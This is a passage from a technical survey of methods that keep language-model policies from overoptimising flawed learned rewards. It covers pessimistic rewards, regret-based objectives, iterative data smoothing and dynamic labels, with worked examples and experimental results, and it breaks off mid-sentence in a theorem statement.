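Theorem 3.3 compares PET's best-of-$n$ policy $\hat\pi$ with any other best-of-$n$ policy $\pi$ that uses the same initial model and the same $n$. It assumes that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal R$ and that all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $N$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

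$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{6\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}}{4\sqrt N}.$$

The concentrability coefficient $C$ and the covering number $\mathcal N$ have the same roles as in POWER's guarantee, and the exponential factor makes this bound equally uninformative for realistic datasets. It has no KL or entropy term, but best-of-$n$ sampling still limits the policy, because no response can become more than $n$ times as likely as in the initial model. With $n=64$, the KL divergence from the initial model therefore cannot exceed $\log 64$, or about 4.2 nats.

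The proof also assumes that the final reward function is the least favourable one for the policy it produces, which can fail when responses tie. An example is the three-option problem in which option 3 won its only comparison by luck, with option 2 always as the reference response. Ordinary fitting gives option 3 an infinite lead. While option 3 has the highest score, lowering that score by one unit improves PET's objective by 0.1 and adds at most 1/1001 to the loss. Once options 1 and 3 have equal scores, lowering option 3's further worsens the fit without reducing the highest score. PET's best solution therefore gives options 1 and 3 a score of about 0.54 each and option 2 a score of zero.

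PET removes option 3's false lead but leaves it tied with a better option. If best-of-$n$ breaks the tie at random, it chooses the worthless option 3 half the time. Its average true reward is then about 0.5, compared with zero under the ordinary reward.

The choice of reference responses matters in the Type II example, where option 3 is good but lost its only comparison. If the initial policy supplies them, 58% are option 3. Lowering the chosen response's score relative to theirs raises option 3's score until it ties for the highest, which partly protects the initial policy's good behaviour.

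### Tests on summaries and film reviews

Xu and colleagues trained policies and reward models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter language model, Qwen-2.5, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The initial model won 25.6% of these comparisons. The table gives the results after optimising the policy with PPO.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | Divergence from the initial model |
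|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward prevented the collapse that the ordinary reward caused. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because a policy 114 nats away is far outside the best-of-64 policies that it covers.

But the pessimistic reward beat the ordinary one with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Over two random seeds, the averages were 41.4% and 40.5%. When the two policies' summaries were compared directly, the judge preferred PET's 57.2% of the time. Against DPO's summaries, it preferred PET's about 51% of the time. PET can replace the KL penalty in this task, but the evidence that it produces better summaries is modest, and it adds a training stage that generates 64 responses per prompt.

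PET also helped when best-of-$n$ sampling replaced PPO. With 64 samples, the win rate was 39.2% using the pessimistic reward and 32.0% using the ordinary one. The ordinary reward's win rate rose from 28.4% with 16 samples to 34.2% with 128, so overoptimisation had not yet begun. PET's advantage here probably came from ranking responses better rather than from preventing a collapse.

In a second task, the model had to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The language model that judged the tone had also produced the training labels, so its score was the true reward. PET with PPO scored 98.3, DPO 95.0, and PPO with a KL penalty 91.8. But PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, so its second run scored about 93.9. DPO scored 95.0 both times, so PET beat it only in the first run.

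### What too much pessimism costs

Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward cut the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, and the two safeguards together did worse than either alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty excludes good policies merely because they are far from the initial model. A pessimistic reward can similarly penalize good responses because annotators have rarely compared them.

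Too much robustness training can also make a reward model less accurate on ordinary comparisons. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models trained on inputs designed to fool them. Policies trained with these reward models drifted less from the initial model, and a judge model preferred their answers. But the strongest version of the training gave the reward model a higher loss on held-out comparisons than it had without such training, and did not produce significantly better policies than the medium version.

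Low scores can also slow learning by making good and mediocre responses harder to tell apart. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. When all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the updates almost vanish. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

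$$v^{-1/3},$$

where $v$ is the average variance of the reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose two responses are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. If the rewards were 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking would be the same but the variance would be 0.0001, and the lower bound on the training time would be about 14 times as long.

A policy can therefore improve slowly even when its reward model ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They shrank the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing the ranking, then put all the reward models on a common scale. The compressed version had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary learned rewards, and training on it raised the true reward much more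 slowly than training on less accurate models did.

Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, although this figure depends heavily on the deliberately compressed model. Combining variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first two passes, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. It lost this advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

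Razin and colleagues did not test pessimistic rewards, and pessimism doesn't always reduce the variance. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves it unchanged, and a large deduction from a few responses can raise it. A deduction is dangerous when it lowers the scores of good responses to the level of mediocre ones. Rescaling can restore gaps that have shrunk evenly, but it cannot separate tied responses, such as options 1 and 3 after PET.

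The initial variance of a reward also doesn't fully predict how quickly a policy learns from it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) constructs a case in which the true reward has higher initial variance than a learned reward, but the policy learns more slowly from it. Under the true reward, the policy first concentrates on a mediocre response, and the variance collapses because the policy rarely produces anything else. A learned reward that underrates the mediocre response leads the policy directly to the best one, so some underestimates are useful.

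*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting a finished reward model to raise the variance of its rewards. This could make up for a flattened reward, but a policy would also learn the reward model's mistakes faster.

### Pessimism at sampling time

A flat reward does no harm in best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs only the ranking and not a gradient. Developers can also change the degree of pessimism without retraining anything. In ordinary best-of-$n$, however, drawing more samples makes it more likely both that one of them is good and that the reward model badly overrates one of the others.

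Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure these effects with a bound on how far best-of-$n$ falls short of a competing policy $\pi$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{R\,C_\pi}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the initial model's responses, and $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient from χPO. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows without limit. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the actual loss grows at this rate.

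Their alternative applies a chi-squared penalty when selecting a response. It draws $n$ responses and finds a threshold $\lambda$ for which the weights

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

average to one. Responses that score below the threshold have no chance of selection. The method then goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first that it accepts.

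Suppose 30% of the initial model's responses are good and score 0.8, and most of the rest score 0.2. One response in a thousand is bad but scores 1 by mistake. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.47, which gives the good responses a weight of 3.3 and the bad one a weight of 5.3. The method returns the bad response about 0.5% of the time, even if it draws a million samples. Best-of-$n$ returns the bad response whenever it appears among the samples, and it almost certainly appears in 10,000 samples.

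With the right $\beta$, the loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. As with χPO, the right $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities, but the guarantee for any fixed $\beta$ does not get worse as the number of samples grows.

The gains in their tests depended on the quality of the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model lowered the accuracy of a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, by 5.6% relative to single responses. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-$n$ and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic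 method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but not the best number of samples for best-of-$n$.

Xu and colleagues tried this method on their summaries with only 64 samples. Its win rate was low, but they thought using so few samples underestimated it, so they left the method out of their comparison.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar, and they subtract a multiple of that error from its reward.

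On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-$n$ peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512 samples. But selecting the most familiar response, without using the reward, gave 80.3% at 512 samples. On the much harder BigBench-Hard tasks, this rule achieved 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the reward and penalty together and 1.7% for the reward alone.

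Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers. In the example Yu and colleagues show, the penalised answer was wrong and also ignored the required format, so the method may partly be detecting formatting errors. It could still reject a correct but unusual answer, which is the problem it was meant to reduce.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward. The methods so far look for a policy whose value is high even under an unfavourable reward. Wang et al. argue that this is the wrong target, because an unfavourable reward may make every policy look bad, and a low value is then no reason to choose a different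 policy.

In their model, the errors in the learned rewards for one prompt can add up to at most $\delta$. Under worst-case value, an adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the policy's most likely response, so the policy's score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\delta\max_y\pi(y).$$

This penalises concentration on any response, however good the learned reward says it is. Under worst-case regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of one response that the policy neglects. The regret is then

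$$\max_y\big\{\hat r(y)+\delta(1-\pi(y))\big\}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)].$$

The policy hedges mainly towards responses whose learned rewards are close to the highest, because neglecting those would lead to the most regret. The table shows the best policies for three responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Criterion | Error budget $\delta$ | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 0) | Average learned reward |
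|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Worst-case regret | 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Worst-case value | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Worst-case regret | 2 | 58% | 33% | 8% | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret criterion achieves a true reward at least as high as the value criterion does. But in that case, always choosing the top response would do at least as well as either. If response A is ranked first only by mistake, the regret criterion gives it more probability than the value criterion does and so protects less. The error budget $\delta$ also ignores how often annotators have compared each response, so the adversary can change the reward of one they have compared a thousand times as easily as that of one they have never seen.

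In GRPO training, the regret criterion becomes a bonus added to the rewards. The bonus is largest for sampled responses with a high learned reward but a low probability under the current policy. This discourages the policy from settling on one response too early. The budget $\delta$ increases as the policy moves away from the initial model.

The tests used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and a separate reward model to provide the gold score. The table gives the highest average gain in gold score during training, over five seeds.

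| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one response only | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The value criterion did worse than using no defence, which supports the argument that it can be too pessimistic. The regret criterion did best, but its simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to a single sampled response, did worse than plain GRPO. The advantage therefore depends on how developers estimate the bonus and set the budget. Wang and colleagues calibrated the budget and tuned the other settings using a stronger reward model than the one used in training. The gold score could still fall after its peak, so a developer would also need a reliable judge to decide when to stop training.

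## Replacing hard labels with the model's own predictions

*Iterative Data Smoothing*, by Zhu and colleagues, changes the preference labels, whereas pessimistic methods keep the annotators' labels and lower the rewards that training derives from them. After each pass through the data, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction. If annotators recorded a preference only once, its label should move towards that prediction before the model has learned much from it, while the model should learn a frequent preference before its labels have changed much.

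### The algorithm

Each comparison $i$ has its own label $l_i$, which starts at 0 or 1, and $\Delta_i$ is the reward gap between its two responses. In round $t$, training updates the reward model's parameters $\theta$ and then the labels:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t;\,l_t),$$

$$l_{i,t+1}=(1-\beta)\,l_{i,t}+\beta\,\sigma(\Delta_{i,t+1}).$$

Here $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss with the current labels, $\alpha$ is the step size for the reward, and $\beta$ is the step size for the labels (not the coefficient of the KL penalty). With $\beta=0$ the labels never change, so the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. With $\beta=1$ every label equals the model's prediction after the first round. Training then stops, because the slope of the loss is the prediction minus the label, which is zero.

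### Several rounds by hand

In the three-option problem, suppose option 1 beat option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and option 3 beat option 1 in their only comparison. All rewards start at zero, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.1$.

In the first round, the model predicts 0.5 for every comparison. The average label for options 1 and 2 is 0.731, so their thousand comparisons push option 1's reward up with a total slope of $1000\times0.231=231$. The single comparison involving option 3 pushes its reward up with a slope of 0.5. Multiplying these slopes by $\alpha/1001$ gives option 1 a reward of 0.46 and option 3 a reward of 0.001.

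The next step updates the labels. Because option 1's reward has risen, the model now predicts only a 39% chance that option 3 beats it, so the lone label becomes $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.39=0.94$.

| Round | Reward of option 1 | Reward of option 2 | Reward of option 3 | Average label, 1 over 2 | Label, 3 over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.94 |
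| 2 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.002 | 0.729 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.003 | 0.729 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.49 | −0.50 | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.49 | −0.50 | 0.012 | 0.729 | 0.39 |

By the third round, the gap between options 1 and 2 is 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. Their average label hardly changes, because the 731 labels that started at 1 fall while the 269 that started at 0 rise. The lone label has no opposing labels to balance it, and by round 16 it is below one half, so the comparison counts slightly in favour of option 1. With fixed labels and the same step size, option 3 would overtake option 1 after about 300 rounds, and its lead would then grow without limit.

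The difference arises because a pair's reward gap changes at a rate proportional to $\alpha$ times the pair's share of the dataset, whereas every label changes at rate $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues want $\beta$ to be much smaller than the reward gap's rate for frequent pairs and much larger than its rate for rare ones.

The method cannot distinguish an unlucky comparison from an informative one. If option 3 had won because it really was the best, the dataset would be identical, and training would reverse a correct label.

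### A pull towards the first round

Each round moves the rewards in proportion to the differences between labels and predictions, then shrinks nearly the same differences by moving the labels. The labels' total movement therefore follows from the rewards' total movement, and some algebra removes the labels from the equations altogether. Zhu and colleagues do not take this step. For a table of rewards, or a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the result is exact if each round makes one update on the whole dataset:

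$$r_{t+1}=r_t-(1-\beta)\,\alpha\,\nabla L_0(r_t)-\beta\,(r_t-r_1).$$

Here $r$ holds the rewards or weights, $L_0$ is the loss with the original hard labels, and $r_1$ is the result of the first round. Iterative data smoothing is ordinary training with slightly smaller steps, plus a pull back towards $r_1$. The pull grows with the distance from $r_1$, but the push from a single comparison is bounded. In the example above, option 3's single win can never raise its reward above 0.02, however long training lasts.

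Returning to the first round is sensible. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that one gradient step from equal rewards scores each option by its wins minus its losses, so stopping there gives pessimistic estimates for rare options without the need to compute confidence widths.

But wins minus losses also depends on how often annotators compared an option. Suppose one option wins 73 of 100 comparisons and another wins 600 of 1,000 against equally good opponents. After one step their scores are 46 and 200, which puts the weaker option far ahead. Further training can correct this, since the win rates imply rewards of about 1.0 and 0.4 relative to those opponents. Iterative data smoothing is meant to allow that correction without letting a single comparison produce an extreme reward.

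### Early stopping beyond a table of options

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that stopping early also helps when options share features. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward with fixed features is a logistic regression on the feature differences between responses. If there are at least as many independent features as comparisons, the model can fit every label perfectly, including those that favour the less preferred response by chance. Gradient descent then keeps increasing the weights, and the loss on new data grows without limit, as it does with the single comparison.

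For normally distributed features and labels that follow the logistic model, Wu and colleagues prove that if training stops at a well-chosen time, the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. In a broad class of problems, the early-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to classify nearly as well as possible, while any model that fits all the labels needs exponentially many.

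The rule is to stop training when the loss falls to the level that the true weights, or a simplified version of them, would achieve. Nobody knows that level in practice, so the theorem assumes a perfectly tuned stopping time that developers can't calculate directly. They can approximate that stopping time by watching the loss on held-out comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Throughout training, the weights stay within 45 degrees of those that some strength of penalty would produce, and the sizes differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. The pull in the equation for iterative data smoothing corresponds to the same kind of penalty, centred on the first round's weights instead of zero. Early stopping, weight penalties and iterative data smoothing are therefore closely related in linear models. Zhu and colleagues did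 not run a comparison with a tuned weight penalty, which would show whether changing the labels adds anything.

### What Theorem 3.3 guarantees

Zhu and colleagues' own analysis follows a single pair in continuous time. Annotators compare the pair $k$ times, and one of the options wins a share $\mu$ of those comparisons. The reward gap in its favour is $d$, and a single number $y$ is the soft label for the recorded winner of every comparison. They start at $d=0$ and $y=1$, and then follow

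$$\dot d=\alpha k\,\big[(2\mu-1)\,y+1-\mu-\sigma(d)\big],\qquad \dot y=\beta\,\big[\sigma(d)-y\big].$$

Theorem 3.3 applies to a training time $T$ for which $\beta T\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1, and $\alpha kT$ is much larger than 1. It states that

$$\big|\sigma(d(T))-\mu\big|\;\le\;\max\Big\{2(1-e^{-\varepsilon}),\;e^{-\mu(1-\mu)\alpha kT}\Big\},\qquad y(T)\ge e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

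The predicted probability moves towards $(2\mu-1)y+1-\mu$, which equals the observed win rate $\mu$ when $y=1$. As long as the label has barely changed, this target is within $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ of $\mu$, and the model has time to reach it. (The published proof bounds the squared error, which is weaker, but this argument gives the stated bound.) With $\mu=0.731$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha kT=50$, the prediction is within two percentage points of $\mu$.

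The guarantee holds only for a limited time. According to the theorem, these equations have a single stationary point, at $d=0$ and $y=1/2$. If training continues long enough, the labels of frequent pairs also approach $1/2$, and the model loses everything it has learned about them.

A more serious difficulty is that the label step $\beta$ and the training time $T$ are the same for all pairs, so the labels of rare pairs also hardly change in the period the theorem covers. Zhu and colleagues suggest, for example, $\alpha=k^{-1/2}$ and $\beta=k^{-1}T^{-2}$. For $k=1000$ and $T=100$, no label moves by more than 0.001%, but a pair with a single comparison develops a reward gap of about 1.1. With $T=1000$, the gap reaches 3.4. Any protection against rare comparisons in this regime comes from short training, so the theorem does not show that smoothing improves on early stopping.

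The eventual collapse to equal rewards, however, comes from a simplification. The equations use one label for the whole pair, but the algorithm keeps one per comparison. With separate labels, training settles at any reward gap where every label equals the prediction. The values in round 50 of the worked example are close to such a point, and the gap between options 1 and 2 is still 0.99. Even with a shared label, there is more than one stationary point when an option won all its comparisons ($\mu=1$), because both equations are then stationary whenever $y=\sigma(d)$. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem B.1 states that the algorithm can settle only at equal rewards, but its proof also uses a shared label.

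A second version of the algorithm, designed to avoid the collapse, keeps the hard labels and multiplies each comparison's loss by $\max(2c_i-1,0)$, where the confidence $c_i$ starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction. With unlimited data, the true rewards are a stationary point of this version. In preliminary experiments, however, it overfitted and did worse than the original. This may be because a comparison keeps some weight once the model scores its winner even slightly higher, as happens with a single comparison, where the predicted probability is then above one half. Further training widens the gap in scores, which raises the weight again.

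### The settings used in practice

For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7. The original label then makes up 30% of the soft label after one epoch (one pass through the data), 9% after two and less than 3% after three. This setting is far outside the theorem's conditions. After one epoch, the bound on the gap between two probabilities is already 1.007, which is uninformative because no such gap can exceed 1.

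In the linear equation, a label step of 0.7 also keeps the model close to its state after the first round. Training converges at a distance from that state of only 0.43 times the step that ordinary training would take next. This figure is only a guide for neural networks, because their features change as they learn, but it suggests that the method resembles training for one epoch and then making modest corrections.

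Zhu and colleagues also restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, because one round of poor labels could damage the model. This is a form of early stopping, and it makes a steadily falling loss curve more likely, so one cannot tell from the curve alone how much the soft labels contribute. They used separate data for choosing checkpoints and for reporting the final loss.

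The simplest way to handle a ranking of several responses is to split it into pairs and smooth each pair's label. Smoothing the ranking as a whole would require a soft label for every possible order, and five responses have 120 possible orders but only 10 pairs.

### Experiments

Zhu and colleagues first simulated problems with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons, based on the construction in which maximum likelihood fails. They used $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$, and averaged the loss over all pairs, so rare pairs counted as much as frequent ones. This loss eventually rose under ordinary maximum likelihood, but with iterative data smoothing it fell until training converged.

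Zhu and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each reward under KL penalties of different strengths, starting from a uniform policy. As the penalty weakened, the policy based on iterative data smoothing approached the highest possible true reward, while policies based on maximum likelihood and on pessimistic maximum likelihood both overoptimised. The pessimistic method might have done better with bounded rewards, which its guarantee requires but this experiment did not use. They also ran only one random seed, and they acknowledge that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn.

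Zhu and colleagues also applied iterative data smoothing to the neural reward models, of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, that had overfitted after one or two epochs of ordinary training. The 6-billion-parameter model again served as the true reward. With smoothing, the loss fell steadily. Larger reward models improved more after the first epoch, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models' predictions make better labels.

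The policy tests used PPO with a weak KL penalty of 0.001 to optimise a 125-million-parameter policy against the reward model with the lowest held-out loss from each method. The true reward kept rising under the smoothed reward model but declined under the ordinary one. This is the best evidence for the method, because both reward models had early stopping. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training hardly reduced test accuracy and the two methods had similar losses, but the policies' true rewards still differed substantially.

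The labels in these tests contained only random errors, the kind that the method targets. The experiments don't show how it performs when annotators share a bias. If most labels favour longer answers, the model learns to predict that preference, and smoothing moves the labels that favour shorter answers towards it.

### Distillation and earlier label averaging

Knowledge distillation used soft labels earlier, training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model predicts. Zhu and colleagues cite findings that this can improve the student even when the two models have the same size and structure. Their algorithm instead uses one model as both teacher and student, and the labels change as the model trains.

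*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses repeated distillation between identical models. Each round reduces the number of basic patterns the fitted function can use. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds leave the model too simple for the data. The proof covers regression with a complexity penalty, so it doesn't apply directly to preference labels, but it is another reason to check the model against held-out data after every round.

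The label update was used before RLHF in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), which applies the same weighted average to classification with wrong labels. It waits for a set number of epochs before changing any label, because early predictions are inaccurate, and gives less weight to examples with uncertain labels. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) separates the method into label correction and re-weighting. Iterative data smoothing neither waits nor re-weights examples. Waiting would work against its purpose, since the labels of pairs compared only once might not begin to soften until the reward model had already fit them.

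Soft labels can also come from other sources. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, describes a reward model whose final training stage used about 350,000 high-quality examples. Some labels reflected how strongly people preferred a response, and others came from ensembles of models. The most reliable comparisons had a fixed label of 0.999, and reliable ties had 0.5. If a comparison is the only evidence about two responses, a label of 0.999 limits the fitted reward gap between them to about 6.9, whereas a label of 1 would push it towards infinity. But a fixed label sets the same target for a single comparison as for a thousand consistent ones.

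### Later evidence

Later comparisons have left out iterative data smoothing, so its reported advantage still rests on Zhu and colleagues' own experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests a new method against 14 others for learning from flawed labels, and Rashidinejad and Tian compare POWER-DL with more than a dozen preference-optimisation methods.

Later work has adopted the warning about overfitting more widely than the remedy. *RLBFF* (2025) cites Zhu and colleagues to justify training its Bradley–Terry reward models for one epoch, but it uses the original labels. One epoch is not always best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from various starting models and datasets, and eight of the 18 best had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also produced good policies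 under PPO.

These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' findings. The scores that Malik and colleagues report depend mainly on whether the reward model ranks the right response highest, and a reward model can become overconfident, which raises its held-out loss, without changing its ranking. So a second epoch harms the policy only if it makes the reward model rank a poor response highest.

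Rashidinejad and Tian raise a different objection to iterative data smoothing, which leaves the reward gap for a rarely compared pair close to its starting value. If training starts from a table of equal rewards, the method treats the two options in such a pair as about equally good. The two authors argue that when the initial policy already favours the better option, a label update should preserve that preference, and that earlier methods do not guarantee this where data are scarce.

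## Labels that hold the model to its starting point where data are thin

POWER fails in the Type II example because its loss does not depend on the initial policy, which favoured the good option. Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels in POWER-DL. These labels keep the policy's preference between two responses near its starting value if annotators have rarely compared the two, and let the preference follow the data if there are many comparisons.

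### Finding the label that stops an update

The derivation gives each response $y$ its own parameter $\theta(y)$, so that $\pi(y)\propto e^{\theta(y)}$. It also simplifies POWER by removing the supervised term ($\eta=0$), weighting all responses equally and setting $\beta=1$. For two responses $y^0$ and $y^1$, let $d=\theta(y^1)-\theta(y^0)$. Then $\sigma(d)$ is the policy's own preference for $y^1$ over $y^0$, meaning the probability that it produces $y^1$ given that it produces one of the two.

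Suppose that this pair makes up a share $m$ of the dataset, and that annotators chose $y^1$ in a share $p$ of its comparisons, with $p$ above one half. A single dynamic label $l$ applies to all of them. If $l=1$, training uses the preferences as recorded. If $l=0$, it reverses them all, and at $l=1/2$ they cancel out. One gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ then changes the gap by

$$d_{t+1}-d_t=\alpha m\big[\,p\,l_t+(1-p)(1-l_t)-\sigma(d_t)\,\big].$$

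(Here $\alpha$ absorbs a factor of two, because both parameters move.) The first two terms in the bracket are the preference that training aims for, and the last is the policy's current preference. The step is zero when the label equals

$$\bar l_t=\frac{\sigma(d_t)-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

After each step, the algorithm moves the label part of the way towards this value:

$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t,\qquad l_0=1,$$

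where $\gamma$ is the label step, a number between 0 and 1.

If the policy's preference already matches the annotators', $\bar l$ is 1 and the label does not change. If annotators chose $y^1$ 73% of the time but the policy's preference for it is only 20%, $\bar l$ is $(0.20-0.27)/0.46$, or about −0.15. Dynamic labels are therefore not always probabilities, since they can fall below zero. The formula also divides by zero if each response won exactly half the comparisons. In that case, reversing the preferences would make no difference, so training can leave the label unchanged.

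### Where training comes to rest

Both updates shrink the same bracketed term. Updating the gap fits the model to the data, while updating the label changes the target the model is fitted to. For a frequent pair, $m$ is large, so the gap moves before the label has changed much. For a rare pair, the change in the label cancels the gap's update before the gap has moved far.

The final gap follows from comparing the two movements. Each label update equals $-\gamma/(2p-1)$ times the bracket, and each gap update equals $\alpha m$ times the bracket. Their ratio never changes, so adding up all the steps gives

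$$d_t-d_0=k\,(2p-1)(1-l_t),\qquad k=\frac{\alpha m}{\gamma}.$$

Training stops when the bracket is zero, and at that point $(2p-1)(1-l)$ equals $p-\sigma(d)$. The final gap therefore satisfies

$$d-d_0=k\,\big(p-\sigma(d)\big).$$

Rashidinejad and Tian use a continuous-time version of the first relation in their proof, but they do not solve for the final gap. The same equation results from minimising

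$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)+\frac{(d-d_0)^2}{2k}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the original labels, and the third is a quadratic penalty for leaving the initial gap. So for an isolated pair, dynamic labels are equivalent to a logistic fit with a pull towards the initial model. Eliminating the label from the updates shows the pull at every step:

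$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\alpha m\big(p-\sigma(d_t)\big)-\gamma\,(d_t-d_0).$$

The data push the model away from its starting point in proportion to each pair's share of the dataset, while the labels pull it back equally strongly for every pair, so the model stays closer to its starting point on pairs with little data. A KL penalty does not do this in the Type II example, where it is too weak to counter a single comparison that supports an unlimited gap.

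The penalty also has a statistical reading. If the dataset has $N$ comparisons, of which $n$ involve this pair, the final gap is the most probable one for someone who starts with a bell-shaped belief about the true gap. The belief is centred on $d_0$ and has a variance of

$$\tau^2=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma N},$$

and $k=n\tau^2$. Choosing the label step therefore amounts to judging how far the initial model's preferences are likely to be wrong. A larger $\gamma$ expresses more trust in the initial model.

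### The same settings for a rare and a frequent pair

In a dataset of 1,001 comparisons, with a label step one hundredth of the learning rate, $k$ is about 0.1 for a pair that annotators compared once and about 100 for a pair they compared a thousand times. If the initial policy's preference for $y^1$ is 0.20 in both cases, then $d_0=-1.39$.

If $y^1$ won the only comparison of the rare pair, then $p=1$. The equation gives a final gap of −1.31 and a preference for $y^1$ of 0.21, so the policy has hardly changed. With fixed labels, its preference for $y^1$ would keep rising towards 1.

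If $y^1$ won 73% of the thousand comparisons, the final gap is 0.88 and the policy's preference for $y^1$ is 0.71. The policy has reversed its initial preference and is now two percentage points below the annotators' rate. The table gives the final preference for other values of $k$.

| $k$ | $y^1$ won every comparison | $y^1$ won 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
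| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

In the Type II example, the good option 3 loses its only comparison, with option 1. The initial policy's preference for option 1 in this pair is 0.27, and with $k=0.1$ it rises only to 0.28. The average true reward is then about 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the initial policy and 0.33 for DPO and POWER.

Dynamic labels would preserve the initial model's bad preferences just as well as its good ones. If $y^1$ is the better response in the rare pair, the annotator correctly disagreed with the initial policy, but training discards the correction. This case looks the same in the data as the Type II example. Dynamic labels are therefore useful only if the initial model's preferences on thinly covered pairs are more reliable than a single human judgement.

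### Theorem 2

Rashidinejad and Tian analyse the two updates in continuous time. Their theorem sets a threshold for low coverage, $m_{\text{low}}$, and another for high coverage, $m_{\text{high}}$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, it requires

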